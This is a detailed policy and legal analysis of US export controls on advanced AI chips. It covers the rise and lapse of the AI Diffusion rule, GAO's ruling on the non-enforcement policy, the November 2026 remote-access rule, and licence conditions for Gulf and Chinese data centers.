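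Several governments complained immediately, which is good evidence of resentment but weaker evidence of lasting harm. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security reported growing mistrust of American technology, which it attributed to US trade actions as well as export restrictions. The tariff disputes of 2025 began before the rule was due to take full effect, so nobody can separate the two causes. The mistrust also continued after the May announcement that dropped the tiers.

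Some critics wanted to keep the system but change the list of countries. Harithas proposed a yearly review of the limits and an intermediate group, with larger allocations and faster National approvals, for countries that improved their enforcement. Anthropic also suggested letting countries with strong security and export controls move up. BIS could have done this by adding countries to the list, without changing the rules for either authorization.

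### Would the conditions have reduced smuggling and remote Chinese use?

According to Harithas, officials could not watch every data center in the world, so the rule was meant to curb smuggling by limiting spare chips in circulation and directing most of the rest to operators that BIS could audit. Microsoft opposed the caps but agreed that certified data centers and strict duties on their operators would make diversion to China less likely.

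Nvidia wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology found in gaming PCs. The second claim was misleading because BIS had widened an exception for chips not meant for data centers. Turkel reported a more serious criticism from the Semiconductor Industry Association, compliance experts and national security analysts, who considered the system unrealistic and unenforceable.

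#### The smuggling cases

Anthropic's comment lists several cases in support of the rule, but some have little to do with AI chips. In one, a South Korean company helped send 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China between 2020 and 2023. The chips averaged about $226 each, compared with roughly $25,000 for an H100. In another, a traveller hid processors in a false pregnancy bump. According to the headline Anthropic cites, they were Intel Alder Lake processors, which are made for ordinary computers.

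A more relevant case comes from Singapore, where, Anthropic wrote, prosecutors had accused local firms of a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Reuters headline it cites mentions only a fraud case of that size involving US servers. Before the Diffusion rule, an ordinary buyer in Singapore needed no licence for such servers.

Under the rule, a single buyer of this size would have needed a licence or an authorization, because the small-order exception stopped at about 1,700 H100s a year. Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million:

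$390 million ÷ $40 million = 9.75

Smugglers could therefore have split the purchase among about ten companies with no common parent. The certificates and notices that went with small orders would have given investigators records to follow, but nobody would have had to approve the sales. Because of this gap, Anthropic asked BIS to lower the limit and proposed that the four departments on the End-User Review Committee choose the new figure.

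The Justice Department cases that Americans for Responsible Innovation cited in 2026 show that buyers evaded the narrower controls on a large scale. The cases also suggest that the worldwide licence requirement would have mattered more than the conditions for authorization holders, because the shell companies behind many of the purchases would probably never have applied for either tier.

BIS would not necessarily have caught more smugglers, because a smuggler who lies to a server supplier can also lie on a licence application, and BIS would have had many more applications to check. Anthropic and Microsoft disagreed about the caps, but both asked for more resources for BIS. The Center for a New American Security pointed to chip factories that did not check carefully enough whom they were making chips for, another weakness that neither tier addressed.

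Anthropic also warned that any delay would give Chinese firms time to stockpile. They had done so before, ordering $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, before the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. But those were open orders for a chip that Nvidia could still sell, so they show how strong Chinese demand was but not how many restricted chips Chinese firms could obtain through other countries.

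#### Renting chips from abroad

Chinese companies that could rent chips did not need to smuggle them. Harithas reported that, besides ByteDance's expected leases in Malaysia, the data center company DayOne was adding 415 megawatts of capacity there by 2026, much of it for ByteDance.

The White House said that the rule would stop countries of concern from using American chips abroad to train advanced AI, while allowing general uses such as banking and telecommunications. The Center for a New American Security wrote that the rule closed a well-known loophole in cloud computing. The rule narrowed that loophole but did not close it, because the Guidelines' training ban covered only models with controlled weights. Chinese customers could generally still have rented chips to train smaller models.

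Glueck argued that chips in a cloud data center were already safe, because the cloud company owns and operates them and knows where they are and how customers use them. The argument is strong on location, because renting a chip does not give a smuggler possession of it. But a cloud company often cannot see what its customer is training, which weakens the claim about use. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor also gets their computing power without taking possession of them.

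When the Trump administration dropped the rule, BIS issued guidance on the same problem. According to Kharon, a company that analyzes sanctions and export risks, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence for chips or cloud services used to train AI for companies headquartered in China if it knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. For the largest models, this test was looser than the one in the Guidelines, under which a Chinese customer's purpose made no difference. A second document listed 11 warning signs of diversion and seven checks for suppliers to make.

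The argument about remote access continued in 2026. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) opposed the Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, and warned that it would put the United States in second place. BIS addressed remote access in the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion rule, so it evidently thought the earlier guidance had left a problem to solve. That supports the Biden administration's diagnosis but does not show that the two authorizations would have been the right remedy.

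### Would buyers have turned to Chinese chips?

Microsoft called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". It expected customers who could not rely on American chips to look elsewhere, as many countries had done with 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. Semiconductor Industry Association head John Neuffer similarly argued, in a statement published by Fortune, that the rule would hurt American chipmakers by ceding strategic markets.

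After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Glueck added that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also argued that demand from restricted countries would pay for the growth of China's chip industry, so the Chinese government would have less need to subsidize it.

Biden administration officials had considered this risk for a year before issuing the rule, according to Winter-Levy. They replied that China could not export many advanced chips because it did not have enough for itself. At the start of 2025, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips. While that lasted, the United States could demand security commitments in return for access to American chips.

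#### China's production

The available figures favoured the officials in the short term. Harithas cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. Anthropic gave the 910C's speed as 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP would be:

780 × 16 = 12,480

That is about 79 percent of an H100. A single foreign company would have needed about 406,000 of these chips to match the final National cap, or more than a fifth of the projected output. Matching one country's allocation would have taken about 63,000, or 3.5 percent. China could therefore have supplied a few favoured customers, leaving fewer chips for its own developers, but not the other destinations as a whole.

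Huawei's 910C also did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, by Anthropic's figures, a serious drawback for a data center with a fixed power supply. Anthropic cited an estimate that only about 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips were manufactured without defects. Chinese developers preferred American hardware. Harithas cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of 263 AI models whose hardware was known. Only two had used Ascend chips, while 31 Chinese organizations had relied on Nvidia. The $16 billion in orders for Nvidia's H20 in early 2025 is consistent with that preference.

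DeepSeek was a poor example for Glueck's purposes. It had trained its models on Nvidia's H800s, so its success showed that a Chinese company could do a lot with restricted American chips, not that a Malaysian data center could manage with Huawei's. Countries could also run DeepSeek's published models on American hardware, so the spread of Chinese models would not necessarily have increased sales of Chinese chips.

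#### The longer term

The officials' reply was about "now and in the near future", and both Winter-Levy and Harithas warned that the advantage might not last. The Center for a New American Security added that performance might not decide which chips countries bought. Many countries had bought Chinese networks and data centers through the Digital Silk Road, China's program of technology projects abroad, because the alternatives were too expensive or too complicated to obtain. Huawei still made about 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment, despite years of American warnings. A buyer in Nairobi might have settled for a slower chip that month rather than wait through a long security review for a better one.

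Harithas considered a third outcome more likely than a general move to China. Countries in the middle group would use up their allocations, buy what they could through authorized companies and, over time, develop their own simpler chips for particular industries. These chips would not match Nvidia's best but would be good enough for many uses. The countries would also rely more on published models, many of them Chinese. Harithas did not expect any of this to happen quickly.

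Chinese chip exports after May 2025 are a poor test of these predictions. On the day it dropped the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend range. According to Kharon, BIS presumed that even storing or servicing these chips was illegal, because Huawei had probably made them with US technology and without permission. If few foreign data centers bought Ascend chips after that, the reason could be the warning, China's own shortage or the removal of the caps. Large Huawei sales would have been equally hard to interpret, because the rule that was supposed to cause them had been dropped.

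How much the long-term risk matters depends partly on how soon one expects very powerful AI. Anthropic expected systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and argued that export controls would do the most good while Chinese chips were still far behind. Harithas accepted that alienating the middle group might be justified if such systems were that close. If the contest lasted for decades, American suppliers would need those countries as willing customers long after Huawei had caught up.

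## What the May 2025 announcement ended and what stayed in the regulations

The Universal and National authorizations were part of US export regulations for 22 months, from 13 January 2025 to 19 November 2026. For the last 18 of those months, the Commerce Department had a policy of not enforcing the rule that created them.

| Period | Legal position | Practical position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 12 May 2025 | Both authorizations were in force and open to applicants | Companies did not yet have to follow most of the rule |
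| 13 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Both authorizations were still in the regulations | BIS did not enforce the rule |
| From 19 November 2026 | BIS had formally rescinded the rule | A narrower set of licence requirements applied |

### From open applications to the announcement

The Census Bureau introduced the filing codes C76 and C77 on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Trump administration took office. The codes let exporters declare a shipment to an approved company, but they did not approve any company. The Census notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, referred exporters to Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, the public list of validated end users. It also called the two authorizations "License Exceptions", which was misleading because each required a decision by the End-User Review Committee.

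Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule two days later. The department had told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, and planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and later a replacement rule.

*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes two versions of the press release. In the web version, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while in a PDF dated 12 May it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate, since Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

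Companies were unsure which rules to follow. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* reported on a meeting of a BIS advisory committee in June 2025. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told the committee that she would advise companies to follow the rules as published. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that some companies had heard they could still use the Diffusion rule's new licence exceptions, even though BIS planned to rescind the rule. Others did not know whether the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 still applied.

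### Whether BIS approved any company

BIS probably never approved a company for either tier. Official statements, law firms' reviews and press reports don't seem to mention any holder.

An approval in use should have left a public record, because Supplement No. 7 lists each validated end user's name, date of designation, approved facilities and permitted items. BIS (2025) explained this when it removed three chip plants in China from the programme in September 2025. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 18 months to June 2026, mentions the programme only in connection with those three plants.

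The list may briefly have omitted an approved Universal holder, because a holder could show suppliers its approval letter until BIS updated the list. But BIS had only 17 weeks to approve applicants before the May announcement, and companies had little reason to hurry because suppliers could still ship to most countries without a licence until 15 May. Some National applicants might also have had to wait for their governments to reach an arrangement with the United States.

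The announcement did not repeal the application procedure, so in theory the committee could still have approved a company. Approval would have required a unanimous vote, and Commerce, which had a vote, had called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The statement fits the other evidence but does not prove there were no approvals, because granting an authorization is not enforcement.

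### What the Government Accountability Office decided

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2025 whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then reject the rule through a fast-track procedure.

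GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement. It reached three conclusions:

- the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect;
- the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing for Congress to review;
- the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to send to Congress.

Commerce and GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished. They disagreed about the non-enforcement policy.

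#### Why the policy counted as a rule

The Congressional Review Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Applying that definition, GAO found that the press release was an agency statement that applied to everyone the Diffusion rule covered and concerned their future conduct. GAO also found that it changed policy, because BIS would no longer require companies to do what the regulations required.

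The Congressional Review Act has three exceptions. Two clearly did not apply, since they cover rules about particular named parties and rules about an agency's management and personnel. The third covers rules about an agency's own organization, procedure or practice that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. An instruction to enforcement staff does concern an agency's practice, so the case depended on whether the instruction substantially affected those rights or obligations.

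GAO found that the policy had a substantial effect because it suspended licensing, reporting and compliance duties, as well as the conditions for using the new licence exceptions. Commerce had supported that conclusion by telling GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

#### Commerce's counter-arguments

Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation. The department relied on a 2018 case, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, in which a federal appeals court held that an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, whereas the Congressional Review Act protects Congress's power to oversee agencies. GAO also pointed out that no further step was due on the non-enforcement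 policy, which Commerce had not issued as a draft or opened for comment.

Commerce's other main argument was that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. Agencies cannot pursue every violation, and GAO had accepted some earlier policies of this kind.

| Earlier policy | Did it have to go to Congress? | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, 2018: prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally | No | Immigration law stayed the same, and only the use of prosecutors changed |
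| Education Department: spare student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments for 12 months | No | Payments remained due, interest still accrued and the penalties would return |
| National Credit Union Administration: stop requiring some credit unions to report income from overdraft fees | Yes | The agency had removed a duty and encouraged credit unions to change how they operated |

Commerce cited the 2018 case and a 2023 decision about a border programme. GAO considered the credit union case more similar to this one, because Commerce was acting as if the whole Diffusion rule were no longer in effect.

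The distinction between these cases is not sharp, because the duties in the Diffusion rule remained in the regulations just as the student borrowers' debts remained due. But the Education Department had set an end date, and borrowers still owed the money. Commerce set no date for resuming enforcement, and a company that shipped chips without a licence had no missed obligation to fulfil later. GAO's conclusion therefore seems sound, although it might have reached a different one about a narrower policy, such as giving low priority to small shipments.

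### What Congress did next

Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. When an agency has not submitted a rule, the Senate customarily treats the printing of a GAO opinion as the start of the period for a fast-track resolution of disapproval.

No such resolution seems to have followed. It would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. A successful resolution could not easily have made BIS investigate anyone, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, it would have cancelled the non-enforcement policy and barred BIS from issuing another in "substantially the same form".

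GAO could not force Commerce to submit the press release. Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent the release to Congress or indicated whether it would.

### When the text finally changed

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda described that rule as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion rule's changes, so it is unclear whether it would have removed the two authorizations. Miller Chevalier reported that BIS then planned a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September.

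The official online regulations still contained the programme on 17 July 2026, when the eCFR's contents page for Part 748, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, listed § 748.15 and all four supplements on validated end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Guidelines for the two tiers were still in place on 26 August.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, seven weeks after its September target, as part of an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips. In its press release, BIS (2026) described only the new controls, but the law firm Wiley confirmed the rescission in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the new rule, but the rescission is already in force.

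The government announced in May 2025 that it intended to rescind the rule, and the rule ended in practice then, so some writers date the rescission to that month. The legal rescission came 18 months later.

### What lapsed, by place

The May 2025 announcement affected countries differently depending on whether AI chip exports to them already needed a licence before the Diffusion rule. The table shows what applied in practice from May 2025 until November 2026.

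| Destination or buyer | Licence needed before 2025? | What fell away in May 2025 | Licence needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed destinations, such as Germany and Japan | No | The new licence requirement and the AIA exception that went with it | No |
| Other destinations with no earlier requirement, such as Poland, Malaysia and Brazil | No | The new licence requirement, the country allocation and both authorizations | No |
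| Other destinations under the October 2023 controls, such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan | Yes, with a presumption of approval | The country allocation and both authorizations | Yes |
| Embargoed destinations, such as China | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Nothing of importance for these chips | Yes |
| Companies based in embargoed destinations, wherever they buy | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Nothing of importance for these chips | Yes |

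The control on unpublished model weights also lapsed in practice everywhere. A separate January 2025 BIS rule requiring chip factories to check their customers stayed in force.

#### Countries with no earlier requirement

In Malaysia, both the licence requirement and the National authorization that offered a way around it ended. A Malaysian company that wanted 20,000 H100s no longer needed the authorization, because its supplier no longer needed a licence. So the company did not have to replace Huawei equipment, vet its staff or send BIS a list of its customers.

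American cloud companies also gained. A company that the 7 percent limit would have restricted to 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia could now install 100,000 there without asking BIS or reporting them. The United States lost the information and security commitments it would have received in return for access to chips.

This lasted until November 2026, when BIS introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, with an exclusion for companies based in the United States.

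#### The Gulf and other countries under the 2023 controls

A Saudi company still needed a licence for the same 20,000 chips, and another for its next purchase. It had lost the faster route of a National authorization, which would have let it install up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 without separate licences.

The delay could be significant. Miller Chevalier found that BIS took longer on average to process licence applications in this period than in the previous four years, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

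Saudi buyers benefited somewhat from the announcement because, with the country allocation gone, a large project could go ahead under ordinary licences if BIS was willing to grant them. A company with good political connections might have preferred this, while a smaller one would have had more use for published conditions and a place on the list of validated end users.

#### Companies based in China and other embargoed destinations

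A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia gained nothing from the May 2025 announcement, because BIS had required licences for such buyers since October 2023. BIS took a year to state this clearly. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance in which BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied worldwide. The non-enforcement policy covered only destination-based controls, and only in deals that did not involve companies from Macau or Group D:5.

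The confusion arose because § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) contained both the old requirement for these companies and the new one for every country, and BIS was enforcing only the old one. A company could not tell the two requirements apart by reading the current regulations. It had to know when BIS had added each part.

Morrison Foerster noted a similar lack of clarity about parts of the Diffusion rule that only wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. Dropping the rule did not necessarily change views BIS already held before January 2025.

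### Could companies still use the 2024 data center programme?

The October 2024 programme would have suited a Saudi operator, since Saudi buyers still needed licences. An approved company did not have to own the facility, as long as it effectively controlled it, according to *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody.

In January 2025, BIS rewrote § 748.15 and replaced the 2024 Data Center VEU programme with the Universal and National authorizations, which shared the name "Data Center VEU". From then until November 2026, the regulations contained no separate 2024 version under which a company could apply.

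The non-enforcement policy could not make a company a validated end user. BIS can remove a restriction's practical effect by declining to punish violations, but a company becomes a validated end user only when the committee votes to approve it.

The 2024 programme had arguably come back, but there is no sign that BIS offered to decide applications under its terms. Miller Chevalier wrote that BIS's informal rescission left the earlier regulations in place, and the 2024 programme was one of them. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* still contained instructions for data center applicants in June 2026, but BIS had rewritten those instructions for the two tiers.

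#### After the formal rescission

The legal position since 19 November 2026 is uncertain. BIS wrote that it was rescinding the worldwide licence requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by" the Diffusion rule. Read literally, that would undo the changes to § 748.15 and restore the October 2024 text. Pillsbury had suggested in May that a formal rescission could return the law to what it was just before the Diffusion rule.

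An investor newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), suggests the opposite. It says that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from § 748.15, which would mean that the 2024 programme was gone too. But elsewhere the article mentions only the removal of the programme's caps. The 2024 version had no caps, so that description would be consistent with a return to that version.

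The list of regulations that BIS amended includes Part 748, but this does not settle the matter, because that part also covers the approval of chip designers, which BIS changed in the same rule.

Whether BIS restored the old text unchanged matters more now than it did in 2024. If the text is unchanged, the programme would be open in any country outside Group D:5 where these chips need a licence, which would now include Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An operator in one of these countries would need confirmation from BIS before relying on the programme.

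### The legal risk for companies

Suppose a supplier shipped 5,000 H100s to an independent Polish cloud company on 1 September 2025 without a licence. The order was too large for the small-order exception, and the buyer had no authorization. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the shipment still violated the regulations as written.

Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. For this shipment, the period would run until September 2030, more than a year and a half after the next president takes office. Formally rescinding the rule would not necessarily help the supplier, because rescission does not normally cancel liability for earlier violations.

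At $25,000 per chip, the order would be worth $125 million and the maximum civil penalty would be $250 million. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary would pay a similar amount, about $252 million, over unlicensed reexports. According to Miller Chevalier, this was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions.

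The risk may also extend beyond the supplier. Pillsbury mentioned General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies from selling, financing, servicing or otherwise dealing in an item they know was exported illegally. In principle, it could affect a bank that lent money against the Polish company's chips or a contractor that repaired them.

A penalty for the Polish shipment is still very unlikely. The supplier could show that it relied on a public announcement by the agency responsible for the rule, and BIS has since described the November 2026 rule as formalizing that announcement. The GAO decision implies that the non-enforcement policy never properly took effect, because Commerce did not send it to Congress. This weakens the supplier's defence only slightly, since GAO ruled on Commerce's duties to Congress, not on exporters' liability.

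Laird's advice to follow the published rules was cautious but not unreasonable in June 2025. Senior officials were promising more enforcement and higher penalties, and BIS had considered extending the time limit for some cases. A small company could not be sure that a statement on a website would protect it years later.

A supplier that relied on the Diffusion rule faced a different risk, that of exporting without a required licence. Suppose it sold 1,000 H100s to a Saudi company in June 2025 under the small-order exception. If the Diffusion rule was in effect, the exception existed, though its wording left unclear whether it covered Saudi Arabia. If the earlier regulations applied, the supplier needed a licence. An ordinary licence would have authorised the sale under either set of rules.

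The most serious mistake would have been to treat the announcement as the end of all the chip controls. A supplier that sold 5,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia without a licence broke a requirement that BIS had never suspended. Companies that rented out computing power to Chinese customers may also face questions. Morrison Foerster reported that, in the November 2026 rule, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already provided such access.

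## Replacement rules and licence conditions for data centers since May 2025

The conditions that have clearly returned since May 2025 mostly concern a data center's customers. Nothing issued since then seems to have revived the Guidelines' detailed security standards or the percentage limits on Universal holders. Government assurances reappeared in a draft rule, but BIS withdrew it.

### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

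Commerce promised a replacement when it dropped the Diffusion rule. The first attempt was "AI Action Plan Implementation", a final rule that BIS sent to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew in March. The White House had published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Miller Chevalier notes that it called for exporting American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". In its regulatory agenda, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News, the government promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad.

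It is unclear why BIS withdrew the rule. BIS never published the text, so press reports are the main source for its contents. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a three-level proposal. The article does not give the proposal's title, but it was probably the same rule. The conversions to H100-equivalents are the author's.

| Size | H100-equivalents | What the buyer would have needed |
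|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300 chips | Up to about 3,800 | A licence, after a faster review |
| Medium-sized installations | Above about 3,800 | Commerce's approval before applying for a licence, disclosure of its business activities and operations, and possibly on-site inspections |
| 200,000 GB300 chips or more, run by one company in one country | About 758,000 or more | A commitment to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, and talks between the two governments on security assurances |

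The draft's requirements for medium-sized installations resemble those of the National authorization, which also combined advance approval with disclosure and inspections. But an approved National holder did not need a licence for each shipment, while a company under the draft would still have needed a licence after getting Commerce's approval.

Under the draft, a company could have installed more than twice the final National cap of 320,000 H100-equivalents before it had to invest in the United States or involve its government. The reported terms included no fixed maximum, even above that level.

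The draft would have been stricter than the AIA exception for companies in the 18 partner countries. Under the exception, a German company could have bought any number of chips for a site in Germany. According to Tom's Hardware, the draft would have required Commerce's approval there too for more than 1,000 GB300s.

Commerce denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It confirmed only that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had used in agreements with Middle Eastern countries. The denial was fair on country groups and national caps, which the reported draft did not include, but less convincing on advance approval, inspections and government assurances, which were all part of the 2025 scheme.

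### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing to a replacement so far. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy.

BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

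#### The threshold for Chinese customers

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in embargoed destinations, or with an ultimate parent there. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 = about 758

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or 200 GB300s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model.

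The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese company 600 H100s at a site in Johor and 300 at a second site. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but if they are linked, their combined total of about 14.2 million TPP does, and the rule applies.

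The law firms' summaries do not make clear whether an operator with ten small Chinese customers would have to add together the computing power it supplies to them. Wiley refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" from an embargoed destination, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies".

#### What operators have to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers to investigate their customers "robustly", including whether people or companies from embargoed destinations directly or indirectly own or control those customers. This is stricter in one respect than the National authorization, under which a company had to list its customers but not show who owned them.

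An operator may also need a licence for chips it already has. If a data center in Johor starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold two years after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centers already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, which Gayed says gives them until 17 February 2027. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This was a change from May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data center operators that its guidance on licences for advanced chips did not require them to stop using the chips they had.

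BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those social media companies use to choose which videos to show. ByteDance could therefore still rent a large cluster in Malaysia to run TikTok's recommendations. The operator would have to make sure ByteDance was not also using the chips to train a general-purpose model, which would be difficult to check.

#### Comparison with the 2025 limits on use

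Paragraph 7 of the Guidelines restricted customers according to the size of the model they trained. The November rule is based on how much computing power the customer receives, which an operator can measure without looking at the customer's work. It also covers running finished models, which the Guidelines left open.

BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, but in January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for sales of chips to Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H100s in Johor may therefore have a better chance of renting them from a Malaysian operator than of buying them.

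#### The five added countries

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier reports the transaction.

The headquarters test resembles the one for the Universal authorization but favours far fewer companies. A British cloud company could have qualified for a Universal authorization and used it in Malaysia. Under the November rule, the same company needs a licence there, as a Malaysian company does.

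American companies gained the most. An American company can put 20,000 H100s in Johor without applying for any status, and the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, must file the reports. Gayed wrote that these reports are monthly and that the first cycle began on 1 December 2026. Holders of Universal authorizations had to report to BIS themselves, four times a year.

### Licences for Gulf data centers

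The terms of individual licences are harder to establish, because US law generally keeps licensing information confidential. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not specify in the announcement.

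At 60,000 TPP per chip, each approval covered the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s. The National cap at the time would have been 100,000 and would not have reached 133,000 until April 2026, so the two companies could buy somewhat more than the 2025 rule would have allowed them at first. Other applicants could not read the terms of these approvals, whereas a Kenyan company preparing an application in January 2025 could have looked up the security standards in the Guidelines.

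Tom's Hardware reported that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, to supply the UAE also required the country to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home.

The 2025 rule did not require foreign buyers to invest in the United States. The nearest equivalent was the Universal authorization's 50 percent limit, which made American companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. A dollar-for-dollar match produces a similar split, but it applies to foreign investors and measures spending instead of chips.

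Tom's Hardware argued that similar terms elsewhere would double the price of the hardware for foreign companies. This overstates the cost, because a company would own a share of a data center or another asset in return for the extra money. The requirement would still exclude companies that could not raise that money, and a sovereign wealth fund could do so far more easily than a Malaysian start-up.

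The UAE's position improved again in July 2026, when a BIS final rule gave it more favourable treatment under the export regulations. Miller Chevalier mentions the rule but does not describe any conditions for data centers.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets BIS review some exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter applies for the licence and certifies that the conditions are met, so the data center takes on its duties through its supplier.

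#### Security

According to BIS's summary of the rule, the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the regulation requires much less. The exporter must "describe the physical security" of the recipient, and BIS set no minimum standard for walls, guards or alarms. BIS also did not require the recipient to follow a cybersecurity standard, vet its staff or hire an outside assessor.

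Officials can still refuse an application if its description is poor. But a Chinese data center buying H200s in 2026 has no published list of security controls to follow, whereas a Malaysian one seeking a National authorization in 2025 would have had to follow about 410.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The test does not cover how the buyer protects the chips.

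#### Customers and models

The conditions on remote use are more precise. The exporter must give BIS:

- a description of how the recipient checks its customers;
- a list of intended cloud customers that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other named destinations, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.

For a data center in China, that list would include nearly every cloud customer. It resembles the customer list required of National applicants, except that the rule does not require an update every six months.

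The recipient may not give remote access to military or military-intelligence users, or to parties on the Entity List. BIS used the definitions of military users in paragraph 2 of the Guidelines. A cloud provider also must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This restriction covers models of any size, whereas the Guidelines controlled only the weights of the largest unpublished models.

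#### Quantity

The rule limits how much an exporter can sell, but not how much one data center can install. The total computing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and the rule would not stop one company from buying them all. BIS could set a lower limit when it reviewed the application.

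### Which conditions have returned

In the table, "undisclosed" refers to the draft that BIS never published. "Not stated" means the official announcement or summary does not mention the condition, although the full terms may include it.

| Condition | Draft withdrawn in March 2026 | Gulf licences | January 2026 rule on China | November 2026 rule |
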